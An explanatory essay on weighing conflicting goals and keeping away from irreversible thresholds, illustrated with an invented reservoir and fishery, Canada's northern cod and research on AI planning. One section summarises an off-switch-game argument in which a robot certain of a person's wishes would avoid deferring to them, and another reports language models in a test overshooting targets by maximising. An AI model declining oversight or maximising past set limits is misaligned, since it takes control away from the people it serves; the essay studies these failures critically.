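The crops grow equally well in every row. If the manager has no reason to choose one crop scale over another, the choice of level is arbitrary too. The last row also shows that the rules require different comparisons. Averages and regrets depend on differences between scores, so adding 30 to every crop score doesn't change the choice under either rule. Maximin depends on the scores themselves, so the manager has to know when the crops are doing as badly as the fish.

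One solution is to give every goal the same range. Economists call a version of this relative utilitarianism. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) explains that it makes the gap between the best and worst outcomes the same size for everyone before adding up their utilities. If the manager rescales each goal to run from 0 to 1 across the three remaining levels, the low level scores 2 in total, the full level 1.1 and the middle level 0.75. Doubling the crop scores no longer changes these totals.

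But a point of flood safety now counts twice as much as a point of crops, because flood safety varies by 40 points across the three levels and crops by 80. If the levels were almost equally safe, a trivial difference in flood risk would count as much as the loss of a harvest. Giving each goal's range equal weight is a reasonable default when the parties have about equally much at stake. Otherwise, it is better to ask people how much of the harvest they would give up to move the fish from their worst score to their best. Their answers may depend on the wording, as they did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, but they will be about outcomes in the valley rather than the units used to score them.

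### When the principal cannot compare

People may have no set rate at which they would trade one goal for another. Someone with incomplete preferences can prefer option A to option B but have no view on whether option C is better or worse than A. The assistant can then rule out only the options that are clearly worse than another, and treat the rest as permissible.

Decision theorists disagree about which options this should leave. Under the maximality rule, an option survives unless a single rival beats it under every reasonable weighting. If every weighting counts as reasonable, full, middle and low all survive. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option only if it is the best one under at least one reasonable weighting. This rules out middle, the level that maximin chose. Tossing a fair coin between full and low gives average scores of 60, 50 and 77.5, which are higher than middle's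 on every goal, so no weighting makes middle the best option.

Middle may still be the right choice, because the coin toss leaves the valley with either a flood score of 30 or a crop score of 20, whereas middle guarantees at least 45 on every goal. Alternating between full and low would be better for every goal if the manager could do it and the good years made up for the bad ones, but a safe year doesn't undo a flood that destroyed a village the year before.

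Treating several options as permissible can also go wrong over a series of decisions. A manager who starts at low may switch to middle, since neither beats the other. A later manager may switch from middle to empty, because empty is safer against floods. Both moves are permissible, but together they leave the valley with a level that is worse than low on every goal. To prevent this, the assistant has to remember the options it has passed up and refuse any option that one of them dominates.

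### Does safety require incomplete preferences?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, makes a stronger claim for incomplete preferences. Developers who train chatbots on comparisons usually make people pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare them. According to the paper, someone with two goals will then weigh them on the spot, using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If the weight on the first goal averages $t$ and has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is approximately

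$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the amounts by which $x$ leads $y$ on each goal and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

An angler who also farms might care only about crops and fish. The weight they give crops varies, with an average of 40 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Full scores 80 more than low on crops and 45 less on fish, so the angler chooses full about 66 per cent of the time and low the rest. Between low and empty, they almost always choose low. An assistant that assumes a single goal would treat the switches between full and low as mistakes.

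Benavoli and colleagues combine this with the off-switch game. In that game, a robot that is certain what a person wants has no reason to defer to them if they make mistakes. Making people choose between things they can't compare could therefore teach a robot to avoid supervision. If people can say that they can't choose, and the robot learns a separate utility for each goal, no other action dominates deferring to a rational person.

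The first step is convincing. It also offers another way to tell conflict from noise, because a person with conflicting goals should reverse their choices mostly on pairs of options that the goals rank in opposite order. The rest of the argument is weaker, because it is the robot's certainty that stops it from deferring. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a single utility from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, without needing incomplete preferences.

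The guarantee for incomplete preferences is also limited. When the robot's plan and the status quo are incomparable, deferring does not dominate acting at once, so the robot may do either. Benavoli and colleagues have it take no action in such cases, which is a sensible rule, but one they have to add. If the person also makes ordinary mistakes, a robot that is certain of their goals again never defers. The paper makes a good case for letting people answer "I can't choose", but it doesn't show that safety depends on allowing that answer.

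That answer would not tell an assistant how to trade one goal for another either. In one of the paper's examples, the method recovered two hidden goals from 100 simulated choices, but only up to a change of scale. The paper also claims that an instruction to shut down should outrank any amount of value from other tasks. A weighted average cannot represent such preferences, which are called non-Archimedean because no quantity of one good can make up for the loss of another.

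### Treating the goals as parties

The manager could also treat the farmers, the householders and the anglers as parties to an agreement. The same approach can apply to one person with conflicting motives, if each part of that person counts as a party.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If all the parties and the planner maximise expected utility, and the planner respects the parties' unanimous preferences, the planner must add up their utilities with some set of weights. For example, if the scores are utilities of this kind, all three parties prefer the coin toss between full and low to getting middle for certain, so a planner who insists on middle overrules everyone. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and it is a weaker argument for weighted sums when parties would rather have a guaranteed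 minimum than a better average. It also assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule in 1950 that does not need a common scale. It multiplies each party's gain over its fallback, which is what that party would get if the talks failed, by the other parties' gains. Suppose that without an agreement the valley would score 0 for crops, 20 for flood safety and 30 for fish. If the farmers had wells, their fallback would rise from 0 to 16.

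| Farmers' fallback | Full | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 |
| 16 | 21,000 | 17,000 | 14,000 |

Doubling the crop scale doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. But the wells change the choice from the low plan to the full plan, even though the farmers would not use them under either. If the parties agree on a lottery, which Nash's rule also allows, the wells raise the chance of the full plan from about 29 to about 43 per cent. The farmers therefore have a reason to exaggerate what their wells can do. Nash bargaining makes sense for parties who can walk away. Fish and parts of a person cannot, so somebody would have to invent their fallbacks. An assistant should also refuse to use the rule when one party's fallback is poor because of what another party has done.

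Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how Harsanyi's theorem changes when the parties disagree about the facts. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but the robot can't carry it out if it gives their utilities the same weights whichever colour it sees.

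Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two such parties only if, at each step, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1 E_1(a) + w_2 P_2 E_2(a)$$

for some starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Here $P_j$ is the probability that party $j$'s beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given its own actions, and $E_j(a)$ is the utility that party $j$ would now expect from the action. If the cake looks red, equal starting weights become 90 per cent for Alice and 10 per cent for Bob. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. When the parties share the same beliefs, $P_1$ always equals $P_2$, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's fixed sum returns.

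If Alice's beliefs give each day's events a probability of 60 per cent and Bob's give them 50 per cent, weights that start equal shift to 97 to 3 in Alice's favour after 20 days. Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial solution, but find it "somewhat cruel", because a part of a person could lose influence because its beliefs about the world are less accurate. They add that a part whose values are easy to work out could spend more effort on prediction, which would give simple values an advantage over complicated ones.

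This is a good objection, although it doesn't apply to their own toy model, where the weights would stay fixed because the parts share one model of the world. It matters for parties that predict differently or can't predict at all. The fish shouldn't count for less because the anglers forecast rainfall badly. Critch doesn't claim that Pareto-optimality is enough for a fair agreement, and points out that serving one party while ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. The theorem describes what the parties would have to accept if they insisted on taking every bet that looked good to both.

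Alice and Bob may be wrong to insist. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each gets 15 on average from the bet, which is worse for both than splitting. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups who both support a two-thirds voting rule because each believes it has more than two-thirds of the votes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites earlier proofs that, when beliefs differ, a planner who maximises expected utility can respect all such agreements only by letting one person dictate. Critch's policy avoids this by tying each party's goals to that party's own beliefs. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* instead requires the planner to respect unanimous preferences only when the parties' beliefs agree.

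Spurious agreement can arise even between parties with the same uncertainty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who both think that a probability $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If a reform is worth $10p - 6$ to one and $4 - 10p$ to the other, each would benefit from it at some values of $p$ in that range, but the two values always add up to −2. So an assistant serving several parties should not adopt a plan merely because none of them can rule it out.

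Critch and Russell (2017) suggest in *Servant of Many Masters* that contracts that settle such bets openly might attract more parties, and that the theorem could help teams or families share one AI assistant. Their result assumes that all the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, he should tell her before they set the weights. The parties also have to keep to the agreement once they know the outcome, and Bob may be less willing to do so if the cake turns out to be red and he loses the bet.

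### Conflicts that nobody planned for

The reservoir's manager has a table and time to study it, but an AI system may meet an unfamiliar conflict between rules, norms or goals while it is working. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) consider such cases in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*. They distinguish five sources of conflict: rules that contradict each other, values with no common unit, shortages of time or space, actions that make another duty impossible, and missing information. Their examples concern an autonomous naval ship, which they simulated 1,000 times in each of two scenarios.

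In the first, the ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor went overboard 5 to 15 nautical miles back. It has enough fuel to go back only 10 miles safely. Jones and colleagues first had it weigh rescues against safe returns. With suitable weights it did well on both, but it sometimes turned for home after spotting the sailor. Many people believe there is a duty to rescue someone once they are in sight, and the weights on the two outcomes did not capture this. A policy that could abandon the search, but never a sailor it had seen, achieved nearly the same results.

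In the second scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can protect only one. Ranking its duties doesn't help it choose, because it has the same duty to all four. Going to the ship where its arrival would save the most expected ransom did better than going to the nearest ship or the one with the highest ransom. This is to be expected, because Jones and colleagues measured success by the ransom saved. The crew of a ship with a low ransom might have preferred a different measure. When some merchant ships had water cannons to defend themselves, a naval ship that ignored this information wasted its protection on them.

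Jones and colleagues use these cases to derive seven kinds of knowledge that such a system needs, including how reliable its information is, what type of conflict it faces and whether a strategy can resolve that type. None of the ten earlier approaches they compare covers all seven. The analysis is a useful list of what can go wrong, but they did not study what people would decide, so the claim that these choices match human expectations rests on their own judgement.

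In their last example, which they did not simulate, pirates approach one ship while an unidentified object drifts nearby. The naval ship must inspect the object and might not be able to find it later. It sends an aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, and goes after the pirates. A rule for weighing the two duties could not have produced this solution, because it only compares options that are already listed. The reservoir's manager could look for a new option too. If a flood wall raised the flood score of a full reservoir from 30 to 70, keeping the reservoir full would be the best choice under the equal-weight average, maximin and minimax regret.

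## Keeping away from irreversible thresholds

The people who use the reservoir disagree about its water level, but none of them wants the dam to burst. Resource managers often start from this kind of agreement. Before weighing goals against each other, they protect what nearly every goal depends on, such as a dam, fertile soil or a breeding stock of fish. They watch most closely for thresholds, levels beyond which a system changes in ways that are hard or impossible to reverse. A weighted average of this year's scores is a poor guide near a threshold because it can be high just before every score falls permanently.

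### An invented fishery

Suppose a bay can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of $N$ tonnes grows each year by

$$G(N) = 0.5N\left(1 - \frac{N}{1000}\right).$$

The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed or when the bay is nearly full and the fish compete for food. It grows fastest when it weighs 500 tonnes, adding 125 tonnes a year. A fleet can take 125 tonnes every year from a stock of that size without shrinking it, and fisheries scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

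Now suppose a cold winter cuts the stock to 450 tonnes and the quota stays at 125. Growth is 123.75, so the stock loses only 1.25 tonnes in the first year. But a smaller stock grows less, so each year's loss is bigger than the last. The stock is still about 434 tonnes after ten years, 403 after twenty and 322 after thirty. It runs out in the thirty-ninth year. The decline over the first decade is smaller than the error in a typical fish survey, so the manager might not notice it.

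With a quota of 100 tonnes, the stock would instead gain 23.75 tonnes in the year after the cold winter. The stock grows by at least 100 tonnes a year at any size from about 276 to 724 tonnes. The fleet gives up a fifth of the maximum catch, but the stock can settle at 724 tonnes, where it would have to lose more than 60 per cent before the quota exceeded its growth. This distance from the threshold is one measure of resilience. The fleet could also take 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 276 tonnes, but the next cold winter would start a collapse.

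Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, defines "pretty good yield" as any sustainable yield of at least 80 per cent of the maximum. He found that fisheries can generally achieve it with stocks at 20 to 50 per cent of their unfished size, whatever the basic life history of the fish. The bay's range is 28 to 72 per cent because its growth curve is symmetrical. When people want different things from a fishery, a range this wide lets the manager leave more fish for anglers and seabirds with little loss to the fleet's catch, without first working out how much a seabird is worth.

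The growth curve is a simplification. Gulland and Boerema warned long ago, in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, that sustainable yield is an inadequate guide when the biology is complex. One alternative they define is the replacement yield, the catch that would leave this year's stock unchanged. After the cold winter, the bay's replacement yield was 123.75 tonnes, so a manager who had recalculated it each year would not have kept the quota at 125.

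### Lost before any limit is broken

Suppose the bay's users agree on two limits. The stock must stay above 200 tonnes, and the yearly catch can't fall below 100 tonnes because the boats would go out of business. A stock of 250 tonnes meets both limits. But it grows by only 93.75 tonnes a year, so even the smallest permitted catch shrinks it, and it falls below 200 in the fifth year. At the same catch, a stock of 275 takes twenty years to fall below 200, and until then every annual report would show the fishery within its limits.

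Viability theory, a branch of control theory, deals with this problem using the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action can keep a system within its limits indefinitely. The bay's kernel starts at a stock of about 276 tonnes. A stock between 200 and 276 tonnes meets both limits today, but no permitted quota can keep it within them indefinitely.

They are lost only because of the minimum catch. If the boats stayed in port for one year, a stock of 250 would grow to about 344 and could then support a catch of 100 indefinitely. One closed year would rescue any stock above 200. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) lists the options for a system outside its kernel: relax a limit, allow stronger action, or change how the system itself behaves, which is usually the hardest. In the bay, somebody could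 pay the crews to stay at home for a year. An assistant that checked only whether the fishery met its limits today would have no reason to suggest this until the stock fell below 200, by which time one year might not be enough.

Alvarez and colleagues use the example of a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus from fertiliser washes into the water, and once there is enough of it, the lake recycles more and stays murky. The farmers need to use at least some fertiliser, and everyone wants phosphorus in the lake to stay below a ceiling. Since the farmers can change their practices only gradually, the water can still be clear when it is already too late to keep phosphorus below the ceiling, even if they cut back as fast as they can. The method requires only the limits, the actions people are willing to take and a model of the lake, so no one has to decide how much clean water a harvest is worth.

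In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) sort states more finely by also asking what happens if nobody intervenes. Suppose the bay's quota is 120 by default, and managers can cut it to 100 with some effort. The stock then falls into one of these classes.

| Stock (tonnes) | Class | What managers can do |
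|---|---|---|
| 400 or more | Shelter | Nothing is necessary, since the default quota is safe |
| 276 to 400 | Glade | Cut the quota until the stock is back in the shelter |
| 200 to 276 | Sunny abyss | Delay the fall below 200, but not prevent it |
| Below 200 | Trench | Nothing they are allowed to do will bring the stock back |

The lower quota brings a fish stock of 300 back to the shelter in about ten years, after which the managers can restore the default.

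Other systems have classes that the bay lacks. In a "backwater", constant effort keeps the system within its limits, but no effort will bring it to a shelter. In a "lake", the system can also stay within its limits, but it can reach a shelter only by breaking one on the way. For example, a company might survive indefinitely by cutting costs every year, or become secure by going through a painful bankruptcy. Some lakes also have a deadline for making this choice. An assistant can do nothing when the system is in a shelter and act early when it is in a glade. In a lake, it should probably explain the choice and let the principal make it, because the limits alone don't determine whether lasting safety is worth a period of harm.

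### Reference points and control rules

Fisheries managers turn these ideas into numbers called reference points. A limit reference point is the size they try never to let a stock fall below, and a target reference point is the size they aim for. The gap between them leaves room for bad winters and survey errors, so it should be wider when managers know less.

Canada sets the limit for northern cod at 40 per cent of the stock that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Below that limit, the stock is in the "critical zone". From 40 to 80 per cent it is in the "cautious zone", and from 80 per cent it is in the "healthy zone". For the bay, these boundaries would be 200 and 400 tonnes.

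A harvest control rule sets the catch for each stock size in advance. For example, the bay's managers might allow a catch of 20 per cent of the stock when it is above 400 tonnes and nothing when it is below 200, with the percentage rising evenly in between. The table shows how the stock would change in a year under this rule and under the two fixed quotas.

| Stock | Growth | Change with quota of 125 | Change with quota of 100 | Catch under the rule | Change under the rule |
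|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | −5 | +20 | 120 | 0 |
| 450 | 123.75 | −1.25 | +23.75 | 90 | +33.75 |
| 300 | 105 | −20 | +5 | 30 | +75 |
| 250 | 93.75 | −31.25 | −6.25 | 12.5 | +81.25 |

Under the rule, the stock settles at 600 tonnes with a catch of 120, which is 96 per cent of the maximum. Having the rule also resolves the argument over cuts before a bad year, when each user would have the most to lose from one. But after the cold winter it allows a catch of only 90 tonnes, which is less than the boats need. The rule can bankrupt the fleet even if it protects the fish, so the managers have to test it against the limits of both and may need a fund to support the boats in bad years.

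In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a more general version of this advice, called the safe minimum standard. He argued that society should keep a renewable resource out of the zone where its decline becomes impossible or too costly to reverse, instead of calculating the ideal amount to use. Richard Bishop added in 1978 that the standard should hold unless its social costs are unacceptably large, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use up the resource. Bishop defended the standard with a game against nature, in which society picks the option whose worst loss is smallest. In 1991 he and Richard Ready showed that another plausible version of the game gives the opposite answer. Besides caution, the standard therefore requires a judgement that irreversible losses deserve special treatment and a decision about which costs are unacceptable.

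### Northern cod

Canada's northern cod show how long recovery can take. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s, when overfishing and extreme cold were damaging the whole ecosystem. A moratorium in 1992 left only limited inshore fishing, and the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

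The stock stayed low for years even though people caught few fish. Since the collapse, natural causes have killed cod much faster than fishing has, mainly because of a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Capelin collapsed in 1991 and still haven't returned to their earlier numbers. By 2026 the breeding stock of cod had reached an estimated 542,000 tonnes, or 2.3 times the limit, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3.7 times. The department estimates a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in the healthy zone.

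Some of this improvement came from moving the limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) explains that the previous limit was roughly 40 per cent higher. Under the new one, the stock had left the critical zone in 2016, although estimates of its size since 1983 had hardly changed. The department had a scientific reason for the revision, because a new model included data back to 1954. But it also acknowledges that further downward revisions have improved the stock's status by more than the growth in biomass supports. If the limit were 40 per cent higher than it is now, the 2026 stock would be at about 1.6 times the limit, outside the critical zone but short of the healthy zone, which starts at twice the limit.

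In June 2026 the fisheries minister raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) cites the stock's healthy-zone status to justify the increase and puts the total harvest rate at 12 per cent. Oceana Canada, a conservation charity, objects in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) that the department is overstating the recovery by shifting its benchmarks and playing down the shortage of food and older fish. The charity expects total removals of more than 65,000 tonnes once catches by foreign fleets and the food fishery are included.

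The department's own projections include a catch very close to that.

| Annual catch (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller stock in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance of being in the critical zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much risk to accept and whether the limit is in the right place. The projections cannot settle either question. They also assume that capelin abundance, which is hard to predict, will remain at recent levels. The minister has a limit to avoid but still no official target for the size of the stock.

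Cod in the nearby northern Gulf of St Lawrence have not recovered. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that this stock was at 30 per cent of its limit in 2025 and has been in the critical zone since 1990.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The bay's threshold of 276 tonnes depends on a growth rate of 0.5, which no real manager would know exactly. If the rate is 0.45, a catch of 100 tonnes is sustainable only if the stock is at least about 333 tonnes. At a rate of 0.4 the stock has to be at least 500 tonnes, and at any lower rate no stock can sustain that catch. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore matter more than a large error in counting the fish.

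Alvarez and colleagues suggest using the "guaranteed" viability kernel, which contains only the states from which the group can stay within its limits under every model its members believe. If the fishers think the growth rate is 0.5 and the biologists think it is 0.45, the smallest stock in the guaranteed kernel is 333 tonnes. With a stock of 400 tonnes, they can agree on a quota of 100 without settling who is right. They still have to agree on how to measure the stock, and they have to share their models with a trusted third party. Somebody also has to decide which models to include, because one member who thinks the growth rate is 0.35 would leave the guaranteed kernel empty.

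The managers also need a buffer because counts are uncertain. Suppose surveys of the bay have a standard error of 20 per cent. If a survey estimates the stock at 300 tonnes, there is roughly a one in three chance that the actual stock is below 276. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the managers would have to cut the catch whenever a survey estimated less than about 412 tonnes. The fleet would then give up some fish in years when the stock was fine.

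A buffer can't protect against a threshold that nobody suspects. A manager who watched only the number of cod, for example, could have missed the collapse of the capelin. But not knowing every threshold is a poor reason to ignore them all, because the usual alternative, maximising a weighted score, requires even more knowledge. The manager would need the same model of the fish, and would also have to know how much weight to give fish, jobs and everything else.

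### Who chooses the limits?

Limits take priority over preferences, so each party has a reason to present its goal as a limit. Suppose conservationists insist on at least 750 tonnes of fish in the bay and the fleet insists on a catch of 100. A stock of 800 meets both demands today, but the largest stock that can sustain that catch is 724, so the stock would eventually fall below 750. The kernel is therefore empty, and one side will have to relax its demand. Alvarez and colleagues call for negotiation when no state satisfies everyone's limits. The bay would need negotiation too, even though many stock levels satisfy both limits at first.

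An assistant can make the negotiation easier by asking what would happen if the system crossed each proposed limit, and how long the damage would take to undo. If the boats could survive a year at 90 tonnes with a bank loan, then 100 tonnes is a strong preference, and the parties can weigh it against their other goals. If the owners would have to sell the boats and the crews would move away, then 100 tonnes is a real threshold. The owners may exaggerate, so the assistant should also check the boats' accounts.

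This test still requires judgement. The biology of cod can't determine whether a 5 per cent risk is too high, or whether the limit should be 40 per cent of some ideal stock. Officials choose such numbers, and the people who bear the consequences may have had little say. The assistant should therefore tell the principal who chose a limit, why they chose it, and how a different limit would change the decision.

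### Sleep, solvency and legal standing

The same approach can help a person who is torn or undecided. Someone who can't choose between a promotion, a novel and a marathon needs sleep for all three, so an assistant can keep their evenings free without deciding which ambition matters most. People can usually recover from lost sleep, so the person can weigh a late night against their other goals. But the assistant should try to stop them from driving home after two nights without sleep, because they may not recover from a crash. An adult may still reject the assistant's limit, so it is best to agree on one while they are rested.

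When a company's departments disagree about strategy, the one thing they all need is often cash. Suppose the company loses £50,000 a month, and any plan to cut costs takes four months to have an effect. It will lose £200,000 before the plan starts to work. With £150,000 in the bank, it can pay all its bills today, but like the stock of 250 tonnes, it can no longer recover without outside help, in this case from a lender or investor. The assistant should warn the departments well before the balance falls to £200,000, while they still have time to argue about what to cut.

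Legal status can work in a similar way. Someone living abroad may not know whether they want to stay. If their visa expires in June and a renewal takes three months, they need to apply by March. The assistant can remind them to apply without knowing what they will decide, since a renewal leaves both choices open.

These cases are easier than the fishery because the assistant can often look up the threshold. Unlike in the fishery, though, an assistant that treats every risk as a threshold will nag the person about bedtimes and bank balances, and may end up running their life. The list of limits should be short, and include only those that would jeopardize nearly everything the person might want if they were crossed.

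### AI systems with a sense of "enough"

An AI system that maximises a score has no point at which to stop, even when it has done enough. Some researchers therefore give AI systems goals with target ranges, like the limits within which the body keeps its temperature, so that both too much and too little count as failure.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning method of this kind. The user describes a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. Before each action, the algorithm works out which results are still achievable. It then chooses among actions, partly at random, so that the expected result stays in the acceptable set. After each action, it updates the set for the next step. The method never combines fruit and money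 into a single score. Many actions are usually good enough, so the system can prefer cautious ones, such as those that resemble what a person would do.

Dima and colleagues prove that the method always succeeds if the initial goal is achievable and the system has a correct model of its surroundings. But the guarantee applies only to averages. A plan with equal chances of leaving 100 or 900 tonnes of fish in the bay has an expected stock of 500 tonnes, which is inside a target range of 400 to 600, yet it has an even chance of ending below the limit. The user can rule out such plans by including the probability of crossing the limit in the goal and capping it at, say, 1 per cent. The paper's numerical experiments used small random problems to measure how much computation part of the method needs. They did not test whether the method keeps a realistic system safe.

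Language models may not keep to a target range even with clear instructions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a quantity close to a target while it drifted at random. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add and saw the resulting rewards and penalties. If the quantity rose too high, the right response was to add nothing and wait. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to manage.

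With two independent quantities, both models sometimes drove one far above its range. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about forty steps, then kept adding to one until it was more than 200 above its target of 100. In another, the model added more and more and finished nearly 11,000 above the target. In the next-to-last step of that run, it earned 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess under the test's formula.

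The models had the full history and separate scores for each goal, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may copy their own recent actions or fall back on maximising, but didn't test these explanations. They ran each task ten times per model, picked out failures by reading the logs, and didn't report how often each kind of failure occurred. Newer models may do much better.

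*BioBlue* also included a small fishery-like task, in which the models harvested a resource that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. At least one unit always grew back, so neither model could destroy the resource. The task therefore tests how efficiently a model harvests, but not whether it would stop before causing a collapse.

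*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that advanced AI systems need rules for enforcing constraints they may not trade away. The runs in which GPT-4o mini drifted after forty good steps suggest that stating such a constraint in the instructions may not be enough. A separate program could check each proposed action and block any that would cross an important limit. To be useful in the bay, the program would have to act before the stock falls to 200, by blocking a catch of 100 tonnes when the stock is at 280 and a cold winter is likely.

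## Preserving resilience and learning while acting

The bay's manager needs to keep the fish stock far enough above its limit that an ordinary storm could not push it below. The manager also needs to know how large a shock the stock could survive and how soon it would recover. Both depend partly on how hard the fleet fishes in good years and partly on facts about the fish that the manager can learn only by managing the stock.

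### Two measures of resilience

In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two properties that people call resilience. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to its usual state. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system, as when grassland becomes scrub.

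In the invented fishery, ecological resilience is the gap between the stable stock, the level where the fish population settles under a given quota, and the collapse point below it. The speed of return depends on the slope of the growth curve at the stable stock, $G'(N) = 0.5 - N/1000$. With a quota of 100 tonnes, the slope is about −0.22, so a small shortfall shrinks by about 22 per cent a year.

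| Quota (tonnes) | Stable stock | Collapse point | Largest loss it survives | Return rate per year | Years to halve a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 724 | 276 | 448 | 22% | 2.7 |
| 120 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 124 | 545 | 455 | 90 | 4.5% | 15 |

Raising the quota from 100 to 120 tonnes gives the fleet a fifth more fish but removes more than half of the stock's ecological resilience. Raising it by another four tonnes halves the remaining resilience.

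Here the two measures fall together, but they don't always, so a manager who judges stocks only by how quickly they recover can misjudge which is more vulnerable to a large loss. Suppose a second bay holds only 500 tonnes of a species that grows twice as fast. Its maximum sustainable yield is also 125 tonnes, and at a quota of 120 its stock settles at 300 tonnes and collapses if it falls below 200. It recovers from small losses at 20 per cent a year, twice as fast as the first bay. But a storm that killed 150 tonnes would cause its stock to collapse, while the first bay's stock would survive the same storm and take roughly forty years to get back to 590 tonnes.

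### Slow recovery as a warning

Within a single bay, though, slower recovery can be a sign that the collapse point is getting closer. Each year's weather pushes the stock up or down. At a quota of 100, about 78 per cent of any small deviation remains a year later, and at 120, 90 per cent remains. Successive counts therefore resemble each other more, and the deviations accumulate. If the weather typically moves the stock by about 20 tonnes a year, its usual spread around its stable size grows from 32 tonnes to 46. In principle, a manager could notice either change without knowing the growth curve.

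Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to destabilise the lake's food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals exist, but it comes from one lake, where the researchers knew which change to expect and were already watching for it.

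Ordinary monitoring has done much worse. Burthe and colleagues (2016) searched 126 long-term records of freshwater and marine species for abrupt changes in abundance and for rising variance beforehand. Of the cases with rising variance, an abrupt change or both, only 9 per cent had both. Another 53 per cent were false alarms, and in 38 per cent the change came without a warning. Rising similarity between successive counts did little better, at 13 per cent. Some of the abrupt changes probably didn't involve a threshold, and the theory predicts no warning for those, but a manager can't tell from a graph which kind of change is coming.

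The bay shows why the signals are hard to use. With twenty annual counts, the estimate of how much one year resembles the last has a standard error of about 0.14, larger than the difference between 0.78 and 0.90. Survey errors of 20 per cent would also hide a spread of 46 tonnes in a stock of 600. Counts, however accurate, give no warning of a storm that kills 250 tonnes at once. *Ecological resilience* (2016) notes more generally that people can often see when a system has passed its breaking point, but have trouble predicting when it will.

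A warning is therefore a reason to count more often or cut the catch for a while, but the lack of one is a poor reason to raise the quota.

### What steady management can hide

Holling argues that smoothing out a system's ups and downs to make it safer, as a manager might try to do with the bay, often makes it less safe. In the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, herds of wild grazers used to arrive in intense bursts and then move on. This held back the most productive grasses and let deep-rooted, drought-resistant ones grow. Ranchers replaced the herds with a moderate number of cattle all year round. The productive grasses took over and output rose, but there were fewer deep roots to hold soil and water. A drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn the land over to woody shrubs.

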